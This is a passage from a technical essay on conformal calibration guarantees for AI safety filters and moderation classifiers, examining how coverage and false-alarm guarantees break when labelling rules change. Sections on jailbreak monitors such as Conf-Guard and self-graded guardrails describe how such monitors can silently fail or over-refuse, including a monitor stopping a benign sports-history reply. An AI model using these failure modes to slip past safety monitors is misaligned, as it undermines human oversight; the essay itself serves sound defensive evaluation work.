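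Gibbs and Candès tested the method on forecasts of how much share prices would move. A fixed threshold failed to cover the swings in the share price of Fannie Mae, an American mortgage company, during the 2008 financial crisis. The adaptive threshold kept coverage near 90%, with deviations no larger than chance would produce. But stock forecasts can be checked against market prices every day for free, while a moderation platform has to pay somebody to read each comment.

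#### A sudden rule change, by hand

In the earlier example of a tightened standard, a new ban doubles the number of unsafe comments from 500 to 1,000 in every 10,000. At α_t = 0.1, the filter misses 10% of the safe comments, 10% of the comments that were already unsafe and 90% of the newly banned ones. Suppose all three miss rates fall in proportion to α_t. The miss rate is then 1.4 × α_t overall and 5 × α_t in the unsafe class. If we replace each err_t with its average, a simplification Gibbs and Candès also use, the updates give the following path.

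| Labelled comments since the ban | α_t | Overall coverage | Unsafe-class coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 86.0% | 50.0% |
| 100 | 0.086 | 88.0% | 57.2% |
| 300 | 0.075 | 89.5% | 62.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.071 | 90.0% | 64.3% |

Overall coverage recovers within a few hundred comments, with only about six extra misses, (0.100 − 0.071)/0.005. Unsafe-class coverage levels off at 64%. The update counts misses on safe and unsafe comments equally, so α_t stops falling once misses of both kinds total 10% of comments.

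The platform can instead keep a separate working rate for the unsafe class and update it only when a comment turns out to be unsafe. In the example, unsafe-class coverage then rises from 50% to 69% after 25 unsafe comments, 79% after 50 and 87% after 100. But the platform has to label every comment to find the unsafe ones. Finding 100 takes 1,000 labels if 10% of comments are unsafe, and 10,000 if 1% are. The proven bound is weaker than these results. It becomes 181 divided by the number of unsafe comments, so the platform needs 1,810 of them to guarantee average unsafe-class coverage within 10 points of the target.

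A larger step speeds up the recovery but makes the sets unstable. With γ = 0.02, unsafe-class coverage would reach 87% after about 24 unsafe comments. But the right working rate in this example is 0.02, and each miss would lower α_t by 0.018, so two misses in a row would push α_t below zero. Every set would then include "unsafe" until enough hits had raised α_t again. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) adjusts the step size as the data arrive and bounds the error over shorter stretches, without the user needing to know the size of the shift.

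#### Labels that still follow the old rules

The guarantee applies to the labels the platform feeds into the update. Suppose those labels still follow the December rules, either because the moderators who supply them have not read the January rules or because the language model that supplies them has the December rules in its prompt. In the example, the miss rate measured against these labels is exactly 10%, so α_t stays at 0.1. The platform's records show 90% coverage, but coverage under the new rules is 86% overall and 50% for the unsafe class.

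Updating on old labels can also undo a correction. Suppose the platform has just used an audit to lower the unsafe class's working rate, α_t, to 0.02, so that the filter covers 90% of that class under the new rules. The filter misses only 2% of the comments that the old labels mark as unsafe, which looks too cautious for a 10% target. The updates then raise α_t back towards 0.1, and unsafe-class coverage falls from 90% back to 50%.

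Wang, Zecchin and Simeone (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction with Corrupted Feedback*, bound the damage from wrong reports of any kind. Apart from a term that vanishes over time, the average miss rate can differ from its target by at most

|F − H| / T + max(α × H, (1 − α) × F) / T

where F is the number of hits reported as misses and H the number of misses reported as hits. Per 10,000 comments in the example, the old labels hide 450 misses and invent 50. The bound is 4% + 0.45%, and the actual shortfall is 4 points.

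In their image experiments, Wang and colleagues randomly flipped reports of hits and misses, and coverage rose above its target while the sets grew. A filter with 90% coverage has nine hits for every miss, so random flips mostly turn hits into misses. Old labels have the opposite effect after a rule is tightened, because nearly all the errors record misses as hits. One of their remedies is to reject reports that can't be true, such as a miss when the set contained every label. That would not help here, because α_t stays in its normal range and each report looks plausible.

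Newer variants have the same weakness. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) revises how it builds the sets as new data arrive, but its long-run guarantee still depends on the record of hits and misses.

### Asking for few labels

Adaptive conformal inference needs a label for every comment, including those the filter has already handled. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (Skalse, Pona and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement with a method called Online Conformal Prediction with Queries (OCPQ). For each item, OCPQ either returns a prediction set or queries the label, but never both, so there is no label to check the sets it returns. This fits a safety monitor that handles most messages itself and passes a few to a person or a stronger model.

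The user fixes a list of possible thresholds m between 0 and 1, a number β that sets the balance between coverage and small sets, and the length T of the stream. For each comment, OCPQ does the following:

1. With probability T^(−1/3), ask for the correct label and return no set.
2. Otherwise, draw a threshold at random, favouring those with the best record, and return every label whose probability is within m of the most likely label's.
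3. After a query, work out what every threshold on the list would have earned and update their records.

The reward for a threshold m is 1 − m(1 − β) if its set contains the correct label and 0 if it does not. The reward for a query is also 0. The classifier gives the vermin comment a 0.35 probability of being unsafe and 0.65 of being safe, a gap of 0.30. Thresholds below 0.30 return {safe}, and higher ones return both labels. If a query in January shows that the comment is unsafe, the reward is 0 for the lower thresholds and 0.96 for m = 0.4 when β is 0.9.

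Because queries are rare, each one has to count for more. At a 5% query rate, each threshold's record rises by 1 when a comment isn't queried and changes by 1 − (1 − reward)/0.05 when it is. A threshold that always misses earns a reward of 0, so its record rises by 1 on 95% of comments and falls by 19 on the other 5%. The average change is 0, which matches its actual reward.

#### The coverage bound

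With the threshold m = 1, the set always contains every label and earns exactly β per comment. The best threshold on the list therefore earns at least β × T in total. Skalse and colleagues prove that OCPQ's expected total is at most T^(2/3) × (2√(ln M) + 1) below the best one, where M is the number of thresholds. No covered comment earns more than 1, so the share of comments covered must be, on average, at least

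β − (2√(ln M) + 1) / T^(1/3)

With 32 thresholds, the amount subtracted is 4.72/T^(1/3).

| | T = 8,000 | T = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Query rate | 5% | 1% |
| Expected number of queries | 400 | 10,000 |
| Amount subtracted from β | 23.6 points | 4.7 points |
| Guaranteed coverage with β = 0.9 | 66.4% | 85.3% |

Over a million comments, the platform can guarantee 90% coverage by setting β to 0.947. Over 8,000 comments, even the maximum β of 1 guarantees only 76.4%. Four hundred random labels would be plenty to calibrate overall coverage under a single fixed standard. OCPQ's guarantee is much weaker because it has to hold even if the standard changes at any time.

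The bound is somewhat stricter than a platform needs because it counts every query as a miss, even though a moderator labels each queried comment. With 8,000 comments and β = 0.9, at least 71.4% of comments on average get either a set containing the correct label or a moderator's decision.

#### The test with rewritten prompts

Skalse and colleagues tested OCPQ on WildGuardMix, a collection of prompts to language models. Some are plain requests, and others are adversarial rewrites that hide what the user wants. The task has 14 labels, one for harmless prompts and 13 for kinds of risk. They trained a small classifier only on plain prompts, and its accuracy on separate test prompts was 0.785 for plain prompts and 0.591 for rewritten ones.

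OCPQ was then run separately on 8,584 plain prompts and 6,404 rewritten ones, querying labels for about 5% of each. On the rewritten prompts with β = 0.75, a list of 8 thresholds gave 77.6% coverage and an average of 5.75 labels per set. With 64 thresholds, coverage was 72.1% and the sets averaged 2.99 labels, but the bound guarantees only about 48% coverage in that case. Adaptive conformal inference, which used every label, produced smaller sets at similar coverage, but the difference was modest given how few labels OCPQ used.

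The rewriting changed the prompts but not the labelling rules, so it tested covariate shift. Each stream contained a single kind of prompt in random order, so nothing changed partway through either run. Another test used 10,000 ordinary photographs followed by 20,000 distorted ones. Coverage worsened at the switch but soon recovered. This was also covariate shift, since distorting a picture of a cat doesn't change its label.

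The theorem allows the labels to change, because it holds for any sequence of items and labels fixed before the run begins. This covers a rule change planned for March, but not one the platform makes because of what OCPQ let through. It also doesn't cover users who adjust their wording in response to the filter.

#### Averages over the whole stream

OCPQ's bound, like that of adaptive conformal inference, applies to an average over time. The algorithm ranks thresholds by their total reward since the start. Suppose a narrow threshold receives 0.02 more reward per comment than a wide one for 500,000 comments, then 0.02 less after a rule change. The wide one needs roughly another 500,000 comments to catch up. A platform that knows when its rules changed would do better to restart the algorithm on that date.

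An adaptive version of OCPQ raises or lowers β to bring average coverage closer to the target. If the target is 90% and the algorithm estimates that coverage so far has been 97%, it sets β to 83% for a period as long as all the previous ones combined. If the rules for labeling changed at the start of that period, a filter that had exceeded its target under the old rules would be set to a lower coverage level under the new ones.

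The average also runs over all comments, so OCPQ can favour a narrow threshold that misses a rare unsafe class. Random queries barely help here, because if 1% of comments are unsafe, 400 queries would find about four. Skalse and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, choosing queries more cleverly can't improve the bound.

### Giving the classifier the rules

With both methods, the platform learns about a rule change only from its effect on the labels, even though it wrote the new rule and could add the rule's text to the classifier's input. Zhu and colleagues used annotators' profiles to predict the annotators' sentiment ratings, and also derived the minimum benefit that this kind of information must provide under posterior drift.

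They compare the best possible classifier that sees only the text with the best possible one that also sees a description of the source, which here is the version of the rules. The second classifier's error rate is lower by at least g × d / 2. Here g is the smallest gap in probability between the most likely label and the runner-up, across all texts and versions, and d is the probability that two versions drawn at random favour different labels for a random text.

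When two versions favour different labels, a classifier whose only input is the text must disagree with at least one of them. It therefore disagrees with a randomly drawn version at least d/2 of the time, and each disagreement lowers accuracy by at least g.

For example, suppose half of a platform's labels follow the December rules and half follow the January rules. The two versions disagree about 5% of comments, and at least 95% of moderators agree on every label. Then g is 0.9, d is 2.5%, and the guaranteed gain is 1.1 points. The actual gain is about twice that, because the uninformed classifier gets the disputed comments wrong under one of the two versions, which is 2.5% of the data.

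The description should add little when the labels do not depend on the source, and Zhu and colleagues confirmed this with pictures of objects in four artistic styles. Giving a small image model the style raised its accuracy from 95.0% to 95.4%. A large model scored 98.6% with or without it.

The theorem shows how much the information helps an ideal classifier, and it assumes that new sources come from the same population as those in the training data. The classifier in the sentiment study could learn from 1,481 annotators, but Karg's collection of hate speech rules has only about three versions for each platform. A classifier can't learn from three examples how the wording of a rule affects labels, so platforms use language models that can already read instructions.

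#### Do the models follow the rules they read?

In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, two open models that take a written policy as part of their input. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* describes a test in which the model applies several policies to each text and scores a point only if it gets all of them right. The larger model scored 46.3% and GPT-5 scored 43.2%, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*. A model can score this low and still apply each policy fairly well. If there were five policies and the errors were independent, 86% accuracy on each would give 47% on all five.

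In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) gave models the policy of the social network Bluesky and compared their decisions with the researchers' own labels. On 1,000 random posts, Google's Gemini 3.5 reached an F1 score of 0.60, against 0.22 for Bluesky's own moderation system. These scores are rough, because only 27 of the posts were unsafe. Adding detailed enforcement rules to the short label descriptions roughly halved how often the models flagged posts and improved F1 by up to 25%. Llama Guard, a specialised safety model, scored 0.14, against 0.44 for the general model it was built from, and giving Llama Guard the full policy did not close the gap.

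That study used one policy, so a model could do well if its default judgments about harm matched Bluesky's. *PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models change their answers when the policy changes. It paired 265 images with 28 policies. A medical policy, for instance, might allow nudity that a family policy blocks. When two policies required opposite decisions about the same image, a model succeeded only if it got both right. A model that gives the same answer under both policies never succeeds, and one that guesses at random succeeds a quarter of the time.

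| Model | Accuracy, first set of policies | Accuracy, second set of policies | Both decisions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 52.0% | 50.7% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 66.6% | 68.9% | 45.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.1% | 78.3% | 50.6% |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 86.3% | 69.9% | 72.1% |
| People | 88.0% | 90.0% | not measured |

Llama Guard nearly always gave the same answer whatever the policy. OpenAI and Google have since released stronger models than the two in the table, and these may follow policies better. Song and colleagues trained their own model, PolicyShiftGuard-7B, on policies from the same families as the first set. Its accuracy fell by 16 points on the second set, whose definitions it had not seen. The second set doesn't seem to be harder, because GPT-5.4, Gemini and people all did slightly or much better on it. The model's accuracy most likely fell because the policies were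 unfamiliar.

*Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) found even larger swings. It scored image filters under five policies on a scale of 0 to 100. One version of Llama Guard scored 100 under the first policy, 42 under the fourth and 0 under the other three.

Text models also handle rule removal poorly. Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026), in *LPG*, took texts that broke a supplied policy and deleted only the rules each text broke, so every text should then have been judged safe. The general model Qwen3-4B changed its verdict to safe for 64% of the texts, and for 82% when it reasoned step by step first. DynaGuard-8B, which was trained to apply user-supplied policies, changed its verdict for only 36%. At that rate, a platform that lifted a ban by deleting a sentence from the prompt would still flag nearly two thirds of the newly permitted content. Just reordering the rules lowered DynaGuard's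 accuracy by 7.4 points.

#### A rule that calibration never saw

None of these tests measured coverage, but the figures for PolicyShiftGuard-7B show what could go wrong. Suppose a platform uses it with an 86% coverage target and calibrates on the first set of policies. The model's answer alone is right often enough on that set to meet the target, so the filter can return single labels. With the same threshold, those labels would be correct only about 70% of the time under the second set.

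Putting the rules in the input turns a revision into covariate shift, but reweighting can't correct for that shift, because no calibration example contains the new rules and the density ratio is therefore infinite. The model may well apply the new rules correctly, but the conformal proof can't establish this, because it relies only on comparisons between new examples and calibration examples.

Some rules that are already in force may be nearly untested too. Majumdar and colleagues asked two open models to cite the parts of Bluesky's policy that supported their decisions on 1,000 posts that Bluesky had moderated. Neither model ever cited 40% of the policy's 177 rules. (Half of the 177 are broad principles and guidelines, which a model may follow without citing.)

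Coverage could extend to a new version of the rules if that version were exchangeable with past ones. For each past version, the platform would find the lowest threshold that covers 90% of comments labelled under it. If the platform then used the highest of these thresholds, the new version would reach 90% coverage with probability K/(K+1), where K is the number of past versions. That probability is 75% with three past versions, and raising it to 90% requires nine, each with its own set of labels. Exchangeability is also doubtful, since platforms revise their rules in response to events and often in one direction for years, as with the loosening since 2024 that Hartmann and colleagues describe.

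Giving the classifier the new rules still helps, because better scores produce smaller prediction sets once the platform has calibrated on new labels. A language model with the new rules in its prompt may rank newly banned comments correctly on the first day, which the old classifier can't do.

### Detecting a change

A platform knows when it rewrites its own rules, but it may not know when a supplier retrains a labelling model, as Jigsaw did with Perspective, or when moderators gradually become stricter. Drift detectors compare recent data with older data and raise an alarm when the two differ.

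*DriftGuard* (Xin, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combines five kinds of monitor for toxicity filters. The monitors track the mix of character sequences in the text, attacks on identity groups, the classifier's uncertainty, the toxicity it predicts, and the toxic comments it misses. An alarm from any of them triggers an update of the classifier.

Xin and colleagues compared earlier and later comments from Civil Comments. The text monitor measured a distance of 0.08, far below its alarm level of 0.30. But the share of comments that attacked an identity group had risen by 3.3 percentage points, and the share that were toxic but missed by 1.2 points. Both increases set off alarms. Xin and colleagues conclude that overall changes in the text are not enough to rely on.

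Their results support a stronger conclusion. The monitors that raised an alarm all used human annotations, either of identity attacks or of toxicity. Those that used only the text or the classifier's output, which covered vocabulary, uncertainty, average predicted toxicity and the share of comments predicted toxic, all stayed silent. (The alarm levels are the researchers' choice, and a level of 0.05 for the text monitor would have caught the shift.)

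A second test switched the classifier's input from ordinary toxic comments to DynaHate, a collection of hate speech that people wrote to fool classifiers. The monitors of uncertainty and predicted toxicity did raise alarms without labels, because the comments were very different. If only the rule changes, the comments and the classifier's output stay the same, so these monitors would miss it. Han and colleagues proved that no method can set every class's threshold without new labels, and their proof also applies to alarms meant to trigger recalibration.

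The monitor for missed toxic comments can detect a rule change if its labels follow the new rules. In the example of a tightened standard, missed unsafe comments rise from 0.5% to 5% of all comments, far more than the half-point increase that triggers DriftGuard's alarm. The same monitor can fail when unsafe content is rare. If a ban doubles the unsafe class from 0.5% to 1% of comments and unsafe-class coverage again falls from 90% to 50%, missed comments rise by only 0.45 points, from 0.05% to 0.5%, which does not trigger the alarm. A platform should therefore monitor the miss rate within the unsafe class, although this takes more labels.

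After an alarm, DriftGuard retrains the classifier on 800 labelled comments, mostly ones the classifier gets wrong or nearly wrong. The share of toxic comments caught rose from 84.5% to 87.8% on Civil Comments and from 71.1% to 85.2% on DynaHate. Retraining on a random selection, balanced between toxic and non-toxic comments, reached 85.0% and 81.7%. The comparison may not be fair, because the published figures for missed comments imply that toxic comments made up about 50% of the Civil Comments test data for one method and 33% for the other. Comments chosen for their difficulty are not a random sample, so the platform needs other labels to calibrate the retrained classifier.

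Xin and colleagues leave policy changes to future work. A simpler check for changes in the labelling itself is to send the same items through the labelling process again, as Pozzobon and colleagues did with Perspective. Suppose a platform has its moderators relabel the same 400 borderline comments every month, and two moderators applying the same standard normally disagree about 12% of them, so about 48 labels differ from the month before. If 72 differ one month, chance is an unlikely explanation, and neither the incoming comments nor the classifier can be the cause. The check only works for the kinds of comment in the fixed set, so the platform has to add new kinds as its traffic changes.

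## What published guarantees for AI safety filters assume

A platform that adopts a safety filter with a published guarantee also adopts the definition of harm used to label its calibration data. Four recent systems offer different guarantees. *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) limits how often an email filter flags legitimate messages. *CONF-GUARD* (Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem, 2026) monitors chatbot conversations and stops a chosen share of attacks in time. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (Davidov, Feldman and colleagues, 2025) predicts how many replies a language model can give to a prompt before one is unsafe. *C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) limits the average risk of a model's output, as scored by a second model.

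| System | Guarantee | Calibration data | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConformalGuard | The filter flags at most a share α of legitimate emails | 2,000 legitimate emails | The public collection that each email came from |
| Conf-Guard | The monitor stops at least a share γ of attacks before the user sees an unsafe reply | 168 to 416 attack conversations | The language models that took part in the conversations |
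| Time-to-unsafe bounds | For at least a share 1 − α of prompts, the first unsafe reply comes no earlier than predicted | About 20,000 prompts with sampled replies | Detoxify, a toxicity classifier |
| C-SafeGen | The average risk score is below a stated limit, with confidence 1 − δ | Outputs for prompts from attack benchmarks | The guardrail model that also controls the output |

Only the time-to-unsafe result is a coverage guarantee in the strict sense. ConformalGuard's guarantee corresponds to safe-class coverage, and Conf-Guard's to unsafe-class coverage. The papers on ConformalGuard and Conf-Guard test a change in inputs, and the other two papers discuss one. None of the four tests a change in the labelling rules.

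### False alarms depend only on the safe class

ConformalGuard gives each email a suspiciousness score and compares it with the scores of 2,000 legitimate emails:

p = (1 + number of legitimate calibration emails that score at least as high) / 2,001

A small p means that few legitimate emails look as suspicious as the one being checked. The filter clears an email if p is above 0.10 and blocks it if p is at most 0.005. Emails in between go to an analyst or a specialist. A legitimate email gets a p of α or less with probability at most α, by the same ranking argument as in ordinary conformal prediction.

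The false-alarm rate is calculated only from legitimate emails, so the guarantee would still hold if attackers replaced every phishing email with a new kind that the filter never caught. Bista and colleagues state that they do not guarantee the detection rate, which differed widely between two models they tested. With a 1% limit on false alarms, BERT, a small language model trained for the task, flagged 0.6% of legitimate emails and caught 99.5% of unwanted ones. GPT-4o flagged 0.1% and caught 56.4%. It returned only ten different scores, and the next lower threshold would have exceeded the limit by flagging 1.5% of legitimate emails.

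#### A rule change for the email filter

The unwanted emails in the study were 71.3% spam and 28.7% phishing. In one of the study's simulations, 2% of emails are unwanted, and the BERT filter raises 58 false alarms per 10,000 emails. Suppose a company uses this filter and then decides to allow spam and ban only phishing. The table assumes that the filter catches spam and phishing equally often. The last column shows the opposite kind of change, a ban on newsletters, which are assumed to make up 5% of legitimate emails. The filter flags 4% of newsletters.

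| Per 10,000 emails | Old rule | Spam allowed | Newsletters banned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate emails | 9,800 | 9,943 | 9,310 |
| Legitimate emails flagged | 58 (0.6%) | 200 (2.0%) | 38 (0.4%) |
| Unwanted emails | 200 | 57 | 690 |
| Unwanted emails caught | 199 | 57 | 219 |

Allowing spam breaks the guarantee, because the filter now flags 2% of legitimate emails, twice the 1% limit. Automatic blocking would exceed its limit by even more, blocking about 1.7% of legitimate emails when the limit is 0.5%. The 1% flagging limit still holds for emails that were already legitimate under the old rule.

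The new false-alarm rate is a weighted average of the old rate and the rate for the added emails, just as unsafe-class coverage is after the rule is tightened.

Bista and colleagues give a bound of α + ε for changes in inputs, where ε is the total variation distance between old and new legitimate emails. The bound holds whatever caused the legitimate class to change, so it also applies to a rule change. Here ε is 1.4%, so the bound is 2.4%. The increase in false alarms depends on how common spam is. In the study's own test set, about half of the emails were unwanted, and allowing spam would have raised the false-alarm rate to about 43%.

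Changing the inputs had a smaller effect in their experiment. They calibrated BERT on legitimate emails from Enron, a former energy company, and it flagged 2.1% of the legitimate emails they tested from another collection.

#### Why a tighter rule looks like an improvement

When the company bans newsletters, its calibration set still contains newsletters labelled legitimate. Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, analysed calibration sets of this kind and proved that the false-alarm rate is at most

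α − [n₁ / (n₀ + 1)] × (m − α)

where n₁ is the number of calibration items that are now unsafe, n₀ is the number that are still safe, and m is the average share of the n₁ items that score above the threshold. If 100 of the 2,000 calibration emails are newsletters and m is 4%, a 1% limit becomes 0.84%. Even if the filter flagged no newsletters at all, the limit would rise only to 1.05%. A tighter rule can therefore do little harm to a false-alarm guarantee, provided that it affects a small part of the safe class. On nine datasets, Bashari and colleagues found that contamination consistently lowered the false-alarm rate.

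The filter misses more unsafe items, and the guarantee does not cover misses. In the table, the filter's detection rate falls from 99.5% to 32% while its false-alarm rate, which is guaranteed, improves. A company that monitored only the false-alarm rate would conclude that the filter had got better.

Part of this cost comes from the new category, but the old calibration labels can also make the filter miss more of the items it could otherwise recognise. *Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision* (Yao, Rava and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which the scores of two classes follow bell curves two standard deviations apart. The user calibrates on one class, but 15% of the calibration items belong to the other. A threshold with a 5% error rate on this mixed set has an error rate of only 0.6% on the intended class. It also misses 70% of the other class, compared with 36% with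 correct labels.

#### Cleaning the calibration set

One way to repair the calibration set after a rule is tightened is to remove the newly banned items. Bashari and colleagues have people label only the highest-scoring items, perhaps 50 of them, and remove those confirmed as unsafe. They show that deleting the most suspicious items without checking them is risky because some are safe. The remaining items then score lower overall than real safe traffic, so the threshold is too low and false alarms exceed their limit.

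The same problem can arise without deliberate cleaning. Bista and colleagues warn that in practice some "confirmed legitimate" emails are ones that the filter cleared automatically. If the calibration set contained only these emails, it would lack the 10% of legitimate emails with the highest scores. After recalibration to a 1% limit, the filter would flag all of that 10% and 1% of the rest, or 10.9% of legitimate emails. Bista and colleagues recommend sampling so that features such as email headers match real traffic, but this alone would not restore the missing high-scoring emails.

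A looser rule requires adding the newly allowed emails to the calibration set, which can make the filter less useful. Once spam counts as legitimate, a 1% limit allows the filter to flag 99 of the 9,943 legitimate emails. Even if all 99 were spam, the filter would flag only 69% of the 143 spam emails. If phishing emails have similar scores to spam, it would catch only about 69% of them too. To do better, the company needs a classifier that can tell spam from phishing.

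### Stopping attacks before an unsafe reply

Conf-Guard covers attacks that unfold over several messages. Its calibration set contains only attack conversations, each labeled with the first reply the user should not see. A monitor scores the conversation after every reply and stops it when the score crosses a threshold. Calibration sets this threshold so that, with probability at least γ, the monitor stops a new attack before the user sees an unsafe reply.

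The guarantee says nothing about harmless conversations, and a monitor that stopped every conversation at once would satisfy it. Zhang and colleagues found no violations in 78 combinations of dataset, setting and classifier, but the cost in false refusals varied widely. They compared monitors at the threshold where 5% of harmless conversations are stopped. With attacks that a Gemini model wrote, 12.5% succeeded against their monitor. With attacks that human testers had written, 47.2% did. (In both tests, the target model had instructions to comply.)

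A guarantee on the share of attacks a monitor stops in time can fail when the definition of "unsafe" becomes stricter, but not when it becomes looser. The opposite is true of a false-alarm guarantee. Suppose the monitor stops 900 of 1,000 attacks in time. A stricter rule can only move the first unsafe reply earlier. If that reply now comes before the monitor's intervention in 60 of the 900 conversations, the share stopped in time falls from 90% to 84%. A looser rule can only move the first unsafe reply later, so all 900 still count as successes. This assumes that the rule change doesn't affect which conversations count as attacks.

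#### Who decides which reply is unsafe

In these datasets, the attacking model labels its own messages and the target model labels its own replies. The default labelling rule counts a reply as a successful attack only if it supplies the restricted information. Adopting a requested persona or tone while withholding that information doesn't count. A platform that also banned certain personas would therefore use a stricter standard than the one used to make the calibration labels.

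The labels can also be stricter than a person might expect. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, the attacker asks about the history of unsporting tactics. The model's second reply mentions fans who set off fireworks outside a visiting team's hotel and a coach who turned off the hot water in the visitors' locker room. The target model labelled this reply a jailbreak, and Conf-Guard stopped the conversation there, which counts as an early detection. A moderator might call it a false alarm, because the reply describes well-known sports history and the clearly harmful requests come later. The reported false-refusal rate covers only conversations without an attack, so it wouldn't include this case.

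Three annotators checked a tenth of the attack conversations from three of the six datasets and agreed with 95.5% of the machine labels on average. They could see each label when judging whether it was correct, which may have raised agreement. At that rate, if errors were independent, about 24% of six-turn conversations would contain at least one label that an annotator rejected, although only some of those errors would change which reply is the first unsafe one.

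Zhang and colleagues calibrated on 10 attack strategies and tested on three others. The guarantee held for most but not all classifiers. They name new attack techniques as one of their two main limitations. Like the WildGuardMix test of online filters, this test changed the attacks but kept the same labelling rules.

### Predicting the first unsafe reply

Davidov and colleagues ask how many times a model can answer a prompt before it produces something unsafe. Let T be the position of the first unsafe reply. Their method predicts a lower bound L(x) on T for each prompt x. With a 90% target, the guarantee is that T is at least L(x) for at least 90% of prompts, minus a margin for sampling error. This holds with a chosen confidence over the calibration data.

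The experiment tested the method on RealToxicityPrompts with Llama 3.2 1B, a small open model that generated about 30 million replies. Detoxify labelled a reply unsafe if its toxicity score reached 0.5. Coverage stayed close to 90% whether few or many replies were sampled per prompt. However, Detoxify supplied the labels for both calibration and testing, so the result shows only that the method predicts Detoxify's labels.

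This kind of bound is very sensitive to a stricter standard, because a single newly unsafe reply can change T. Suppose each reply to a prompt has a 0.1% chance of being unsafe, independently of the others, although the method does not need independence. The 90% bound is then 106 replies, because 0.999¹⁰⁵ is 0.90. If a stricter standard raises the chance to 0.3%, coverage becomes 0.997¹⁰⁵, or 73%. Coverage falls by 17 points even though the labels of only 0.2% of replies changed. Lost coverage still cannot exceed the share of changed labels, as in the earlier result, but the label here is T rather than the label of a single reply. The chance that at least one of the first 105 replies becomes unsafe is 19%.

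A looser standard can only delay the first unsafe reply, so the bound stays valid but becomes too cautious.

If the developer has kept the old replies, it can recalibrate for a stricter rule without generating new ones. The first reply that is unsafe under the stricter rule can't come later than the first one under the old rule, so it is already in the stored data. Under a looser rule the developer may need more replies, because sampling may have stopped before reaching one that the looser rule counts as unsafe.

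Davidov and colleagues acknowledge that Detoxify's labels may be wrong and suggest testing the bounds against human labels. They also say that a change in prompts could undermine the method, and that the guarantee holds only on average over all prompts. A developer therefore can't pick the prompts with the highest bounds and expect 90% coverage among them.

### When the guardrail grades its own work

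C-SafeGen produces text one claim at a time. A guardrail model checks each claim, and the system goes back and rewrites claims that the guardrail considers too risky. The risk score of an output is

risk = 1 − (the guardrail's probability that the output is safe)

The system then calculates an upper limit on this risk from calibration outputs. If 500 of them have an average risk of 5%, for example, the limit at 95% confidence is about 7.5%. (The theorem is worded as a limit on the risk of a single output, but the formula supports only a limit on the average.)

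C-SafeGen's guarantee concerns only the guardrail's risk scores, not human judgments or written rules. If the platform bans insults against political parties in January, the scores do not change, so the guarantee is unaffected. But the share of outputs that moderators would call unsafe equals the average risk score plus the average difference between the moderators' posterior and that score. C-SafeGen limits only the average risk score.

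That difference may well be larger after filtering, because the guardrail also determines which outputs remain. Kang and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the basic algorithm samples from the model's original outputs, except those the guardrail rejects. Suppose moderators would call 40% of the model's answers to a prompt unsafe. If the guardrail approves 10% of the unsafe answers and 95% of the safe ones, the approved answers make up 4% + 57% = 61% of the original output. Moderators would then call 4/61, or about 6.6%, of the approved answers unsafe.

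If a new rule bans a further 10% of the model's original answers and the guardrail approves 95% of those, the unsafe share of approved answers rises to 13.5/61, or 22%. The guardrail's average risk score and the certified limit do not change.

In the published tests, C-SafeGen's method had the lowest risk of the six compared, and all the certified settings stayed below a 10% limit. These tests support the statistics but are weak evidence about harm as people would judge it, because the same guardrail steered the output and scored its risk. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the certification relies heavily on the quality and coverage of the classifier, and that new kinds of queries or attacks could compromise safety after deployment.

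*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that most evaluation pipelines treat a judge model's output as the truth or apply informal corrections. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) compared six judge models on about 350 prompts in six languages and found that the models were less reliable on subjective criteria and nuanced harms.

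*Noisy but Valid* (2026) treats the judge's outputs as noisy labels. The method measures the judge's error rates on a small labelled sample and accounts for them in a statistical test on a much larger set. As with prediction-powered inference, if the platform has just changed its rules, the small sample has to be labelled under the new ones.

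## What an evaluation report can certify

People often rely on an evaluation report months after somebody ran the tests. Suppose a platform measures 90% coverage for its safety filter in December, revises its rules in January, and shows the December report to a business customer in February. There is a short argument against relying on it:

1. The 90% figure concerns labels that moderators made under the December rules.
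2. The customer wants to know how the filter handles content that counts as harmful in February.
3. Nothing in the report connects the December labels to the February ones.

The customer therefore can't tell from the report what the filter's coverage was in February. Coverage may have fallen or even risen.

### Replies to the argument

The 90% coverage figure concerns the December labels, because the proof of coverage uses nothing else. Calibration provides no evidence that the moderators were trying to identify real harm, or that real harm stays the same when somebody edits a rule, though both may be true. A filter would also reach 90% coverage if it were calibrated on labels that recorded only whether a comment was longer than 50 words.

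A researcher comparing two filters can use an old standard or a new one, as long as it stays fixed. Otherwise, the difference in scores could come from the rules. But an old standard can mislead a customer choosing a filter for the current rules. Suppose filter A covers 92% of comments under the December rules, filter B covers 90%, and every prediction set contains one label. The January ban then changes 5% of labels from safe to unsafe. If A marks 10% of those comments unsafe and B marks 80%, A's coverage falls to 88% and B's rises to 93%.

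Another reply is that some harms have stable definitions. In the earlier bot example, the label records what an investigation found about an account, and changing the rules doesn't alter that finding. Instructions for making a nerve agent are probably closer to this case than hate speech is. But labels can change when new people apply the same definition, as happened in the mental health stigma study. A safety team that relies on a stable definition should therefore show that its labelers still apply it the same way.

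The best reply is that new labels can connect the two standards. If the platform relabels even a modest sample under the February rules and publishes the result, the third premise is no longer true. (Assumptions such as constant error rates or a preserved ranking can also connect the standards, but the old labels can't confirm them.) So the argument applies only to reports without such a sample, and how much it matters in practice depends on what companies publish.

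### How system cards handle a change of standard

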